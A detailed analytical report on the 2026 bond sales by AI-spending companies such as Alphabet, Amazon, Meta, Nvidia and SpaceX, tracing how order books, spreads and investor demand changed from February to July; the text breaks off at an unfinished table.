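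The longest of Alphabet's seven tranches, a 40-year bond, was first offered at about 120 basis points over Treasuries and priced at 95, less than half the spread Oracle had paid a week earlier. Alphabet's ten-year bonds carried 4.8% interest, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026), compared with 5.7% for Oracle's. Buyers also accepted weak legal protection. The research firm Covenant Review found "no meaningful restrictive covenants", RTÉ's *Alphabet sells rare 100-year bond to fund AI expansion as spending surges* reported. Restrictive covenants are clauses that limit what a borrower may do.

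Oracle and Alphabet are very different borrowers but had similar coverage, so Oracle's special terms cannot be the main explanation for February. Demand for new corporate bonds was generally strong. On the day of Oracle's sale, the energy-equipment maker GE Vernova sold its first bonds, and final orders were 8.2 times the $2.6 billion on offer. That sale had nothing to do with a hyperscaler's financing plan, though its much smaller size made a high ratio easier to reach.

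On 10 February Alphabet raised another £5.5 billion and 3.055 billion Swiss francs, in what were then the largest corporate bond sales in both currencies, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026). Investors ordered just under £30 billion of the sterling bonds, about 5.4 times the amount sold, according to GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond tells us about the credit cycle* (2026).

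One tranche of Alphabet's sterling sale was a £1 billion bond that matures in 100 years. No technology company had sold a 100-year bond since Motorola in 1997. Investors ordered £9.5 billion of Alphabet's, according to City AM's *Google’s 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears*. For the rest of the sterling sale, orders were about 4.5 times the amount sold.

The usual buyers of such long bonds are life insurers and pension funds, which owe payments decades into the future. When interest rates fall, they need more money today to cover those payments, and long bonds help because their prices rise then. Few companies sell bonds this long, so these buyers have little to choose from. An analyst quoted in MoneyWeek's *Alphabet 'is planning a 100-year bond'* considered sterling a logical choice because Britain has many of these investors.

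A 100-year bond is also less different from a 30-year bond than its name suggests. At a yield of 6%, £1 due in a century is worth about 0.3p today, so nearly all the bond's value comes from its interest payments, and mostly from the early ones. For a bond trading near its face value, a small rise in yield lowers the price by about:

fall in price (%) ≈ rise in yield (percentage points) × [1 − (1 + y)^−n] ÷ y

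Here y is the yield as a decimal and n is the number of years to maturity. If yields rise from 6% to 6.1%, a 100-year bond loses about 1.7% of its value and a 30-year bond about 1.4%.

GlobalCapital warned of much larger losses, citing a 100-year bond that Austria sold in 2017 and that had since fallen to 58.6% of its face value. But Austria's bond yielded only 2.1% at issue, and at that yield the same formula gives a loss of 4.2%. Alphabet's higher interest rate makes its bond far less sensitive to changes in yields and also limits the loss from a distant default. If Alphabet paid interest for 30 years and then nothing more, the buyer would lose payments worth about 17% of the purchase price.

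Despite the large order book, this bond's price did not jump either. Greg Venizelos, a strategist at the wealth manager St James's Place, told City AM that demand looked "solid rather than exceptional", because the bond was not trading at a notable premium.

### Relief and warnings

Many investors saw Oracle's sale as the end of a scare. A trader at the fund manager Allspring said it could be "the all-clear" for taking risk in investment-grade bonds, according to The Star. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence thought the spread on the 40-year tranche could narrow by 50 basis points from its opening level of 225. The banks cut the spread by 30 basis points before the bonds priced, which left buyers 20 of the possible 50.

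Bank of America's analysts argued that Oracle had reduced uncertainty about hyperscaler borrowing, which they called "the key risk going into 2026." They wrote, as Lichtenberg and Roytburg reported, that investors already expected up to $300 billion of hyperscaler bonds that year, so a new sale would hurt the market only if supply proved much larger. By early July the bank had counted $194 billion, well ahead of that pace, and wrote that investors were pushing back.

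Others were more cautious from the start. Two Morgan Stanley analysts expected Oracle's bonds to do well at first but remained "cautious longer term" because the company would need large sums for several more years, according to The DESK's *Investor Demand* (2026). After Alphabet's dollar sale, credit strategists at Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan predicted that heavy borrowing would widen spreads across the corporate bond market. Morgan Stanley's Vishwas Patkar compared the outlook with 1997–98 and 2005, when corporate bonds did poorly but the credit cycle did not end.

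TwentyFour Asset Management praised Oracle for telling investors how much it would borrow, and warned that hyperscalers that were less clear might have to pay wider spreads. That warning came closest to describing what happened to Amazon in July.

### February as a starting point

Alphabet's dollar sale in November 2025 drew about $90 billion of orders for $17.5 billion of bonds, or 5.1 times. Across that sale, Oracle's in September and Meta's in October, peak orders averaged 4.6 times the amount sold, weighted by size. Measuring the fall in coverage from February instead of the autumn therefore makes it only about half a point larger. High coverage was still possible in August 2026, when Alphabet drew peak orders of about $115 billion for another $25 billion of bonds, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026).

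February looks more exceptional over a longer period. Credit Flow Research listed the largest dollar bond sales and the largest final order books up to October 2025. Eleven sales had raised $25 billion or more, and only the food company Mars's sale in March 2025 had a higher final ratio than Oracle's 4.3. Pfizer's $31 billion sale in 2023 and AbbVie's $30 billion sale in 2019 were not on the list of order books, so their final ratios were below 3.

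A decline from February's level towards 3 would therefore have been a return to normal for sales of this size, and Amazon's final ratio in March was 3.2. Its ratio of 1.6 in July was lower than any on Credit Flow Research's list. The lowest there is 2.1, for a 2013 sale by the telecoms company Verizon that was almost twice as large as Amazon's July sale.

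## How did demand change in the sales from March to June?

No company tried to sell new bonds in the US market on Monday 9 March 2026, because war in the Middle East had pushed oil prices up by 30%. Markets steadied overnight after President Trump hinted that the war would end soon. On Tuesday morning, Amazon announced bond sales in dollars and euros, which together became the largest corporate bond sale in history, according to IFR.

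### Amazon's $37 billion

Amazon sold its dollar bonds on 10 March and its euro bonds the next day. Companies usually sell the euro bonds first because Europe's trading day starts earlier, but investors were nervous and the banks wanted the dollar sale to shape their expectations. Companies sold $66 billion of dollar bonds on 10 March, the most ever in one day, according to MUFG's *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026). Amazon's $37 billion sale and a $16 billion sale by the industrial group Honeywell made up most of that total.

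The war may even have increased demand, as MUFG thought investors were seeking safety in companies with strong balance sheets. Robert Tipp of the fund manager PGIM told Transport Topics that companies now had a clearer interest in protecting their credit quality than governments did. Another fund manager, Slawomir Soroczynski of Crown Agents, warned against reading Amazon's sale as a sign of demand for corporate bonds in general, since few borrowers are as strong.

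Demand in dollars hardly changed from February. Orders for Amazon's bonds peaked at $126 billion, nearly matching the peak for Oracle's. The ratio of orders to bonds sold fell from about 5 to 3.4 because Amazon sold $12 billion more in bonds than Oracle.

Amazon had good reason to take the extra money, because it planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 and had also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. IFR expected this spending to push its free cash flow below zero. After the sale, Amazon's debt was $122 billion, up from $58 billion at the end of October. The banks earned $84.7 million in fees on the dollar bonds, or about 0.23% of the amount sold.

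The longest tranche, due in 50 years, opened at 155 basis points over Treasuries and priced at 130. The Bloomberg column *Amazon’s Mega Bond Sale Is Cheap — For a Reason* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) argued that the price was low because investors already faced too many such bonds, and their appetite would "soon reach a natural limit". John Servidea of JPMorgan, which led both parts of the sale, was less worried. He told IFR that hyperscalers might sell as much as $400 billion of bonds in 2026, and that Amazon's sale had only brought the total back in line with what the market expected.

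The euro sale had much lower coverage. Amazon first aimed for at least €10 billion and sold €14.5 billion ($16.8 billion) in eight tranches, the most any company had ever raised in euros. IFR's total of $158 billion covers orders for both currencies. Subtracting the $119 billion to $126 billion of dollar orders leaves $32 billion to $39 billion for the euro bonds, or 1.9 to 2.3 times the amount sold.

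Amazon had already sold bonds in March with orders worth about twice the amount sold, and hardly anyone treated this as a warning. GlobalCapital's *Amazon delivers record breaking euro bond debut* (2026) described demand for all eight tranches as strong, though Amazon paid a little more than Alphabet.

### Meta's return in April

Meta sold $25 billion of bonds on 30 April, again in six tranches. Peak orders were $96 billion, down 23% from $125 billion for its $30 billion sale in October. The coverage ratio fell about 8%, from 4.2 to 3.8, a smaller drop than Amazon's. It fell less than orders did mainly because Meta sold less. Had Meta sold $30 billion again, the same orders would have covered the sale 3.2 times.

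The ratio therefore understated demand in March and overstated it in April. Investors may have ordered less partly because they knew Meta was offering less, but orders fell by a larger percentage than the size of the sale did.

Meta also paid wider spreads than in October on nearly all the tranches. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) reported this increase and some signs of investor fatigue. The 40-year bond's spread of 147 basis points was also well above the 115 that Meta paid on 30-year bonds in August 2024, according to PitchBook.

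Some of the increase probably had little to do with Meta, because spreads on investment-grade bonds in general did not return to their prewar, early-February level until June. But Meta had also given investors new reasons to hesitate. It had just raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion, The Technology Express reported, and on the day of the bond sale its shares had their worst fall in six months. Shareholders doubted that the spending would earn enough, and bondholders had the further worry that it would probably lead to more bonds.

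### Euros, francs, yen and Canadian dollars

No hyperscaler in the earlier table sold dollar bonds in May, but borrowing continued in other markets. "The dollar market is becoming crowded," said Karl Schamotta, a strategist at the payments company Corpay, in The Star's *Alphabet returns to euro debt market for AI deal* (2026). Alphabet had relied most on other currencies, which accounted for about half of the $86 billion it had raised since the start of 2025. US companies could also save money by borrowing in euros and swapping the proceeds into dollars, according to Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* (2026).

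Order totals are public for four of the large sales outside dollars. Amounts are in billions of the currency sold.

| Sale in 2026 | Amount sold | Orders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, euros, 11 March | 14.5 | about 28 to 34 | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| Alphabet, euros, 5 May | 9.0 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Alphabet, Canadian dollars, May | 8.5 | just over 20 | 2.4 |
| Amazon, Canadian dollars, 8 June | 14.0 | just over 28 | 2.0 |

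Measured demand for Alphabet's euro bonds depended on when in the day orders were counted. Orders had reached €25.2 billion before the banks cut the spread, according to a Bloomberg report in Advisor Perspectives (2026). That was 2.8 times the amount sold. At that point the bonds offered an average yield about 40 basis points above that of Alphabet's existing debt. By the time the bonds priced, this average concession had fallen to 8.8 basis points, compared with 7.8 in Alphabet's previous deal, and orders had dropped by 27%, Treasury & Risk (2026) reported. Alphabet lost about 0.9% of its orders for each basis point cut, which is close to the average Hotchkiss and colleagues found for dollar bonds. Its euro investors responded to the cut much as bond buyers normally do, but there were few of them for a sale that size.

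Amazon raised 2.82 billion Swiss francs on 12 May. It increased the amount several times during the sale, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts* (2026), but all six tranches priced around the middle of the spread range the banks had first suggested. Amazon apparently used the strong orders to borrow more rather than to narrow the spread. Three days later Alphabet sold ¥576.5 billion of bonds, the most a foreign company had raised in yen. Reuters' *Alphabet sells yen bonds worth $3.6 billion* (2026) reported that the bank Mizuho called demand strong, but Mizuho was one of the underwriters.

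Amazon's sale on 8 June was the largest corporate bond sale ever in Canadian dollars, beating a record Alphabet had set a month before. Orders came to only twice the amount on sale, even though the timing was good. Investors expected more than C$20 billion of interest payments in the first half of June, and changes in the main Canadian bond index were pushing funds to buy longer bonds, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Sells C$14 Billion in Bonds, Sets Canadian Record*.

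The banks cut the spread on Amazon's 30-year Canadian bond by only about 5 basis points, to 110. Dollar sales usually open with a spread much further above the final one, which attracts extra orders from investors looking for a bargain. This difference explains some of the gap between the ratios of 2 in Canada and 3.4 in the United States, but probably not most of it. At the average rate of order loss in Hotchkiss and colleagues' data, opening with a spread 20 basis points higher would have raised Amazon's peak ratio to about 2.4.

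The size of the sale mattered more. At C$14 billion, it made Amazon one of the ten largest borrowers in the Canadian investment-grade market. A portfolio manager noted in Wealth Professional's *Tech giant raises $14 billion in Canada's largest corporate bond sale* that the 30-year tranche alone was C$4.75 billion, while the Canadian government usually auctions its own 30-year bonds C$3 billion at a time. Fund managers sold other bonds to make room, including long-dated utility bonds and the notes Alphabet had issued in May. Canadian corporate spreads widened by 2 or 3 basis points but stayed more than 30% below their five-year average. Chris Whelan of TD Securities said, "Each deal will feel a bit heavier for the next month."

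A ratio of 2 in Toronto is not equivalent to a ratio of 2 in New York, because the Canadian market is much smaller and Amazon was trying to raise a large amount for a market of that size all at once. But if Slok's chart had included these sales, it would have shown a ratio close to 2 in May, two months before the low in July. Either the chart leaves them out or the ratio fell from 5 to below 2 much less steadily than the two end points suggest.

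### Nvidia's surprise

Nvidia's bonds should have been easy to sell. The company had not sold any since 2021, when it raised $5 billion, so few funds held much of its debt. Analysts expected it to generate more than $200 billion of free cash flow in its current financial year. The market had also improved, according to *Nvidia joins AI borrowing frenzy with $25 million bond sale* (2026; the headline should say "$25 billion"). The United States and Iran had agreed to end their conflict, spreads were at their lowest since early February, and investors had been adding money to US investment-grade funds for 13 months in a row.

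The company raised $25 billion on 15 June in seven tranches, up from a target of about $20 billion. It skipped the investor calls that normally come before such a sale, and the bonds surprised investors. The banks first offered the 30-year tranche at 90 basis points over Treasuries and priced it at 65. Eight days later, SpaceX paid 175 basis points over Treasuries for the same maturity.

Orders for Nvidia's bonds peaked at $85 billion, or 3.4 times the size of the sale. Amazon had lost 6% of its peak orders in March, and SpaceX would soon lose 18%. If Nvidia's loss was within that range, its final orders were between $70 billion and $80 billion, or 2.8 to 3.2 times the size of the sale.

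Nvidia's peak ratio of orders to bonds on sale was the same as Amazon's in March, but investors had ordered $41 billion less. The same orders would have covered a $37 billion sale only 2.3 times. A source in *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale* (Azhar, Bautzer and Kachwala, 2026) said the company capped the sale at $25 billion to keep its spreads low. Nvidia was less interested in raising money for new investment than in creating a widely traded bond that would show its borrowing costs.

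The low spread left buyers little protection. By 26 June the spread on Nvidia's 20-year bond had widened by 8 basis points, which cost buyers about 1% of the price, and the 30-year bond had done about as badly. A 1% loss is small for a bond that long, but it was unpleasant for investors who had bought from one of the world's most profitable companies in a rising market.

### SpaceX's bonds start to fall

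SpaceX was a very different risk for investors. Earlier in June it had raised $86 billion in the largest share sale ever, and by 19 June it had more than $100 billion of cash. But it was spending far more than it earned, and S&P expected that to continue through 2030. "The equity market owns the upside, bondholders don't," said Grant Nachman of Shorecliff Asset Management, quoted by Treasury & Risk (2026). Bondholders get only interest and the original loan back, however well the rockets and data centres do.

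SpaceX sold its bonds on Tuesday 23 June, the day after its shares lost 16%. Orders still peaked at about $89 billion, so the company increased the sale from $20 billion to $25 billion. The banks cut the spread on the ten-year bond by about 25 basis points, to 140, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX’s Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026). That was still about 40 basis points above the average for bonds with similar ratings. By the close, orders had fallen to $73 billion, or 2.9 times the sale. They fell most for the 20-year and 30-year bonds.

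The bonds traded badly from the start. By Thursday evening buyers had lost about $305 million relative to Treasuries, or 1.2% of what they had paid two days earlier. One large dealer was quoting the 30-year bond at a spread up to 28 basis points wider than at issue, and traders could not remember another recent deal weakening so sharply, according to a Bloomberg report in Advisor Perspectives (2026).

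At the final spread, investors had asked for $48 billion more than they received, yet they did not buy enough of the cheaper bonds to stop the price from falling. Some of the $48 billion must have come from investors who asked for more than they wanted, or who hoped to sell at a quick profit. Traders blamed those seeking a quick profit, whom they call fast money.

Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, suggested other causes: the earlier fall in SpaceX's shares, the larger size of the sale, and the difficulty of pricing such an unusual company. The shares had been fairly stable since the bonds were priced, so the extra supply better explains the continuing losses. The bonds may also have been priced too high. SpaceX had borrowed at lower spreads than Oracle's bonds were trading at, and after SpaceX's bonds fell, the two companies' spreads were roughly in line.

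The decline continued for weeks. The 30-year bond's yield rose from 6.7% at issue to 7.3% in just over two weeks (后, 2026, *测试市场极限！美国6家超大型AI企业今年狂发2400亿美元债券，为何遇冷*). A rise of that size cuts the price by about 7%. Prices from GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*, given per $100 of face value, show how far all five bonds had fallen by 21 July.

| Maturity | Sold, $ billion | Issue price | Price on 21 July | Fall, in points |
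|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 7.0 | 99.92 | 97.71 | 2.2 |
| 2033 | 6.0 | 99.84 | 96.60 | 3.2 |
| 2036 | 6.0 | 99.83 | 94.66 | 5.2 |
| 2046 | 2.5 | 99.93 | 91.19 | 8.7 |
| 2056 | 3.5 | 99.45 | 89.73 | 9.7 |

Together, buyers of the five bonds had lost about $1.2 billion, nearly 5% of their money, before counting interest. The longest bond in the table lost much more than the shortest, partly because long bonds lose more for any given rise in yield. Yields rose by about 0.5 percentage points on the 2031 bond and 0.8 on the 2056 bond, so investors had turned against SpaceX's debt at every maturity.

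Treasury yields were also rising, which lowers the prices of all fixed-rate bonds. But SpaceX's spreads widened by up to 66 basis points, according to GlobalCapital, so most of the increase in the yield on its 30-year bond came from the wider spread rather than from higher Treasury yields. The bond had not recovered by mid-August, when it traded at 89.44 and yielded 7.54% (FXStreet, 2026).

### What the losses did to confidence

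Before SpaceX's bonds began to fall, Treasury & Risk suggested that weak trading in Nvidia's debt might make investors more careful. Two disappointing deals in two weeks then gave them a practical reason to be. Funds that buy new bonds only for a quick gain can add billions to an order book, but they have no reason to place orders once new bonds start falling. Long-term investors also learn that they can wait a week and perhaps pay less. By 13 July, investors were reportedly hesitating to buy more AI bonds after the falls in Nvidia's and SpaceX's.

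Investors had not turned against every company borrowing for AI, though. In late June, the spreads on Alphabet's long bonds from February were still tighter than at issue. Losses were broader by 28 July, when 78 of 91 bonds that hyperscalers had sold in 2026 yielded more than at issue, by a median of about 22 basis points, according to Murugaboopathy (2026). Some of that increase came from higher Treasury yields, and some followed Amazon's July sale.

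Supply was also heavy. Companies sold $175 billion of investment-grade bonds in the United States from 1 to 23 June, already a record for the month. Losses and heavy supply both discourage buyers, and Amazon's next sale came only two weeks after SpaceX's, so the order totals are not enough to separate the two effects.

### Two steps, both at Amazon

Amazon's two sales account for the whole fall in the peak coverage ratio for dollar bonds. Orders reached $103 billion at Alphabet's February sale, and the ratio dropped by 1.7 between that sale and Amazon's in March. It dropped by another 1.1 between SpaceX's sale and Amazon's in July. From Amazon's March sale to SpaceX's, the ratio moved by no more than about 0.4 from one sale to the next and rose slightly overall. If the ratio is calculated with final orders instead, Amazon's sales account for about nine-tenths of the fall.

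The dollar value of orders began to fall later, at Meta's sale in April. By June, investors were offering Nvidia and SpaceX at least $40 billion less than they had offered Oracle in February for a sale of the same size.

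## What happened when Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds on 7 July?

Amazon's banks opened the sale on a Tuesday morning with eight tranches, maturing in 3 to 40 years. It was the third $25 billion bond sale by a technology company in just over three weeks, after Nvidia's and SpaceX's. SpaceX's bonds were still falling in price. Bank of America called the Amazon sale a "surprise", Gerut reported.

### Why Amazon was borrowing again

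Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion of cash in the year to March, 30% more than in the year before. But it spent almost all of that on property and equipment. Its free cash flow, the cash left after that spending, fell from $25.9 billion to $1.2 billion. Chief executive Andy Jassy told analysts in April that the cloud business pays for land, power, buildings and chips six months to two years before it profits from them, so faster growth means more spending up front.

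Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, about $50 billion more than its operations had brought in over those twelve months. Its agreement to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI could widen the gap to $100 billion. The July sale brought Amazon's bond sales for the year to $92 billion, more than Alphabet, Meta or Oracle had sold.

Those sums lend some support to what unnamed people told Bloomberg that day. They said the sale completed Amazon's dollar funding for 2026 and that any further dollar sale would be opportunistic, according to Transport Topics. SiliconANGLE went further, reporting that Amazon had told its underwriters it did not plan to borrow again that year. That version turned out to be wrong. Amazon sold sterling bonds in September, as Bahceli reported for Reuters, and on 1 December set the terms of $13 billion of dollar convertible notes, according to Second Order by TKN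 (2026), in *Amazon closes a $13 billion convertible, due 2030*. Convertible notes are debt whose holders can also profit from a rise in the company's shares.

In February, Oracle had won orders by publicly announcing that it expected to sell no more bonds that year. Amazon's message reached the market through unnamed people and did not rule out more sales. Bank of America thought Amazon's deal would "inject even more uncertainty" into the outlook for supply, whereas it had written the opposite about Oracle's.

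### A third of the orders disappear

Orders peaked at $62 billion. The banks then cut the spread on the 40-year tranche from about 145 basis points over Treasuries to about 125, and total orders fell to almost $41 billion, according to GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading*. That was a drop of 34%, compared with about 6% in March.

Amazon had lost an even larger share of its orders in November 2025, when it sold $15 billion of bonds. Investors initially ordered about $80 billion, then withdrew around half of that as the banks cut the spread, according to Hoffman and Laniyan in *US IG Wrap*. The table compares the three dollar sales, with amounts in billions.

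| Amazon sale | Amount sold | Peak orders | Final orders | Orders lost | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 15 | about 80 | about 40 | about 50% | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 37 | 126 | 119 | 6% | 3.2 |
| July 2026 | 25 | 62 | 41 | 34% | 1.6 |

Final orders in July were almost the same as in November. November's orders would have covered a $25 billion sale 1.6 times, exactly as July's did. The March sale was unusual, so comparing July with March makes it look as if orders suddenly collapsed.

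Amazon still did worse in July than in November, because it had to offer more yield to get the same orders. Hoffman and Laniyan wrote that deals in that November week carried minimal concessions, while in July Amazon's longest bonds yielded 18 to 21 basis points more than its existing debt. A banker they quoted in November was relaxed about the lost orders, saying that when banks bring the yield down to a fair level, investors "get more price sensitive and they jump out". The banker added that people expected another Amazon deal the next year anyway.

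Investors withdrew $21 billion of orders as the 40-year spread fell by 20 basis points, or roughly $1 billion for each basis point. At that rate, a further cut of 15 basis points would have left only enough orders to cover the $25 billion on sale. This estimate assumes that the 40-year tranche was typical of all eight and that orders fall at a steady rate, which they rarely do, but it suggests that the banks could not have cut the spread much further. They also had little reason to sell more bonds. Amazon had increased its March sale by at least $7 billion in response to strong demand, but in July it stopped at $25 billion, the minimum that early reports had mentioned.

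Some of the missing $21 billion may have been padding, meaning orders for more bonds than investors actually wanted. In March, buyers received on average 31 cents of bonds for each dollar they ordered. Suppose a fund wanted $100 million of the July bonds, expected to receive the same share and ordered $320 million. Buyers in July received 61 cents per dollar, so the fund would have received about $195 million. Once its managers heard that the order book was smaller than in March, they had good reason to reduce the order, even if they were happy with the new spread. It is impossible to tell from the totals how much of the drop was padding and how much was sensitivity to price.

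### Long bonds were the hardest to sell

Investors placed about 20% more orders for Amazon's five-year bond than for its 30-year bond, according to a report citing unnamed bankers and investors. In Oracle's February sale, peak orders were about 50% higher for the 30-year tranche than for the five-year, but the 30-year tranche was also larger. Without the sizes of Amazon's two tranches, we can't tell which had the higher coverage ratio.

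Amazon also paid a larger concession on its longest bonds than one investor had expected for the sale. Andrzej Skiba of RBC Global Asset Management expected Amazon to pay 10 to 15 basis points more than on its existing bonds, according to 金融界's *AI融资“轰炸”债市！亚马逊(AMZN.US)250亿美元发债引发科技债抛售* (2026). Bank of America's figure for the longest bonds was 18 to 21. Amazon's fixed interest rates ranged from 4.60% to 6.25%, according to The DESK's *Amazon issues bumper debt offering* (2026), and the 40-year bond presumably carried the highest. On a 40-year bond at that rate, an extra 20 basis points of yield lowers the price by about 2.9%.

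Before the banks cut the spread, the concession on Amazon's 40-year bond would have been about 40 basis points. Alphabet's euro sale in May started at a similar level, and its banks cut the average concession to 8.8 basis points, losing 27% of the orders. Amazon's banks stopped at around 20 basis points on the longest bonds but lost 34%. The concessions are only loosely comparable, because Alphabet's figure is an average across maturities and Amazon's covers only the longest bonds, but Amazon's buyers clearly demanded better terms.

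### Older bonds fall to meet the new ones

Many investors had to sell existing holdings, often other hyperscaler debt, to make room for the new bonds. 金融界 reported that John Lloyd of Janus Henderson compared this to selling one house to buy another, except that these bonds were already plentiful and most portfolios were nearly full. Lloyd did not think the companies' credit had deteriorated.

Spreads on hyperscaler bonds widened by 6 to 15 basis points that day, according to Bank of America. The spread on Amazon's bond due in 2046 widened more, by about 21 basis points to 97, according to Trace, the US system that records corporate bond trades. That would have lowered the bond's price by about 2.5%. The spread on Alphabet's bond due in 2066 widened by about 12 basis points, to 98. Alphabet had sold that bond in February at a spread of 95, so the widening on the day of Amazon's sale erased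 what buyers had gained on the spread since then. Amazon's and Alphabet's Canadian-dollar bonds also weakened.

Bank of America also thought the sale had helped push the ten-year Treasury yield up by 8 basis points. Banks and investors do sell Treasuries to hedge large corporate deals, but the Treasury market is so big that $25 billion of new bonds is unlikely to explain most of that rise.

Amazon's older bonds fell by about as much as the concession on the new ones. If Bank of America measured the concession against prices before the announcement, the new bonds were no longer cheap by the evening, because the older ones had fallen to the same level. If it used prices from later in the day, buyers still had a bargain, and the new bonds should have rallied afterwards. Instead, two weeks later, the 30-year and 40-year bonds were down about two points with almost no change in spread, according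 to GlobalCapital. The first reading therefore fits better, and Amazon and the investors who already held its debt bore the cost of the concession, while the new buyers made little lasting gain.

This may also help explain why so many orders disappeared. A fund that planned to sell an old Amazon bond and buy a new one could have gained about 40 basis points of yield at the opening spread and that morning's prices. The banks then cut the spread, which removed about half of that gain. A fall in the older bonds' prices removed most of the rest, so by the close the fund had little reason to trade.

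### Bank of America's verdict

Bank of America wrote that "investors are pushing back," but judged that the pushback was not yet very significant because investors mostly expected the heavy spending and demand was strong. The bank underwrites many corporate bonds but did not manage this sale, which Barclays, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley handled.

The note's description of demand as "robust" relies on the peak figure for July's orders, 2.5 times the amount sold. By the time Amazon set the price, orders had fallen to 1.6 times the amount sold, and "robust" is a generous description of that level of demand. GlobalCapital observed that a $41 billion order book would be a triumph for most borrowers, but most borrowers sell far less than $25 billion of bonds in a day.

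Trading after the sale better supports Bank of America's view. SpaceX had a final ratio of 2.9, and its longest bonds then lost up to 10% of their price. Amazon's ratio was barely half that, but its long bonds lost only about 2%. Their spread changed little, so most of that loss came from rising Treasury yields. The investors who stayed in Amazon's order book seem to have wanted the bonds at that price. A smaller book of such buyers can support a new bond's price better than a large one full of investors who hope to sell within days.

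### The only sale behind July's figure

Apollo's *Cover ratios for hyperscaler bonds declining* (2026) came out eight days after the sale, and its July figure appears to be based on this deal alone.

Two separate counts show no other candidate. By 董's figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX had sold about $182 billion of investment-grade dollar bonds in 2026 after Amazon's deal. The seven sales from February to 7 July that have public order totals add up to the same amount, so these companies made no other large dollar sale in early July. Murugaboopathy's analysis for Reuters appeared on 29 July, but its tally for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle stops at 7 July, and its most recent new-issue concession also comes from an Amazon deal. Apollo does not name the companies in its chart, so a smaller borrower could still have contributed.

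One other large bond sale in July involved a hyperscaler. Sopaipilla Investor, a holding company tied to the asset manager BlackRock, sold bonds to pay for a Meta data centre campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock subsidiaries own 80% of the project and Meta owns 20%. The banks began marketing the bonds at about 287.5 basis points over Treasuries, more than twice the spread on Amazon's 40-year bonds, according to Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center* (2026). That report is dated 24 July. According to Proximo's *BlackRock closes $12.5bn US data centre bond* (2026), the $12.5 billion sale closed around 28 July. That was nearly two weeks after Apollo published its chart.

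## Why did investors order less?

In his July note, Slok linked the fall to the supply of hyperscaler debt. Fund managers gave similar but more detailed explanations, and some also doubted whether AI will earn back what it costs. Others pointed to rising interest rates and falling technology shares. These explanations overlap but differ on which bonds should have lost buyers and when.

### Too many bonds

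The data firm Dealogic counted about $244 billion of bonds sold worldwide in 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX, more than twice their total for all of 2025. TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* (2026) dates the count to 9 July. Zhitong Finance's *AI融资狂潮降温？* (2026) reports that the six companies made up nearly 15% of US investment-grade sales that year and more than half of the growth in supply.

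Investors had expected heavy borrowing, but probably not this quickly. In April some bankers estimated that the hyperscalers' largest bond sales could total more than $100 billion over the rest of the year, according to Energy Connects' *AI Juggernaut Rumbles on Even as Markets Whipsaw*. Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon sold that much in dollar bonds in the ten weeks to 7 July.

Other totals from the same summer range from $132 billion, from the fund manager Vanguard (cited in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*), to $489 billion, from Goldman Sachs (cited in Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*). Bloomberg's figure, in Transport Topics, is in between.

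| Count | What it covers | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, to July | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, apparently in dollars only | 132 |
| Zhitong Finance, to 8 July | Dealogic's six companies, investment-grade dollar bonds only | 182 |
| Bank of America, early July | Hyperscaler bonds, apparently worldwide but without Nvidia and SpaceX | 194 |
| Dealogic, to 9 July | Six companies, worldwide | 244 |
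| Bloomberg, to 7 July | AI-linked debt worldwide | 335 |
| Goldman Sachs, late July | AI-related bonds and loans worldwide | 489 |

The first four counts agree after allowing for differences in what they cover. Dollar sales by Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta total exactly $132 billion, which suggests that Microsoft had sold none. Nvidia and SpaceX add $50 billion, making $182 billion. Sales in euros, sterling, francs, yen and Canadian dollars add roughly $62 billion more, bringing the total to $244 billion. Bank of America's number is exactly $50 billion below Dealogic's, so it probably leaves out Nvidia and SpaceX.

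If supply was the cause, orders should have fallen as the companies sold more bonds, and broadly they did. Oracle's sale, the first dollar bond sale of 2026 by any of the six companies, drew peak orders of $129 billion. Amazon's July sale, which came after the six had sold $157 billion, drew $62 billion. But the decline was uneven. Amazon's March sale drew $126 billion, almost as much as Oracle's, after $45 billion had already been sold, and SpaceX's sale drew slightly more than Nvidia's earlier one. With only seven sales, anything else that steadily worsened between February and July would fit the data about as well.

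### How a fund runs out of room

Many funds limit how much of any one company's debt they hold, so that a single default can't do too much damage. Brij Khurana, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, said investors were reluctant to hold too much of one borrower's debt because these companies would probably sell more bonds within months, Zhitong Finance reported. Travis King, who runs investment-grade corporate bonds at Voya, said investors all knew more AI bonds were coming and wanted to keep some room and cash for the next deal.

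Bond indices generally weight each company by the value of its debt, so a company that borrows more takes up more of the index. In *How Diversified Is Your Portfolio, Really?*, Slok (2026) put the hyperscalers' share of the US investment-grade index at 2.7% in July 2025 and 4.8% in August 2026, and estimated that it could approach 10% by 2030.

Suppose five companies share those weights equally, and a $10 billion fund copies the weights but may hold no more than 1.5% of its money, or $150 million, in any one company.

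| | July 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
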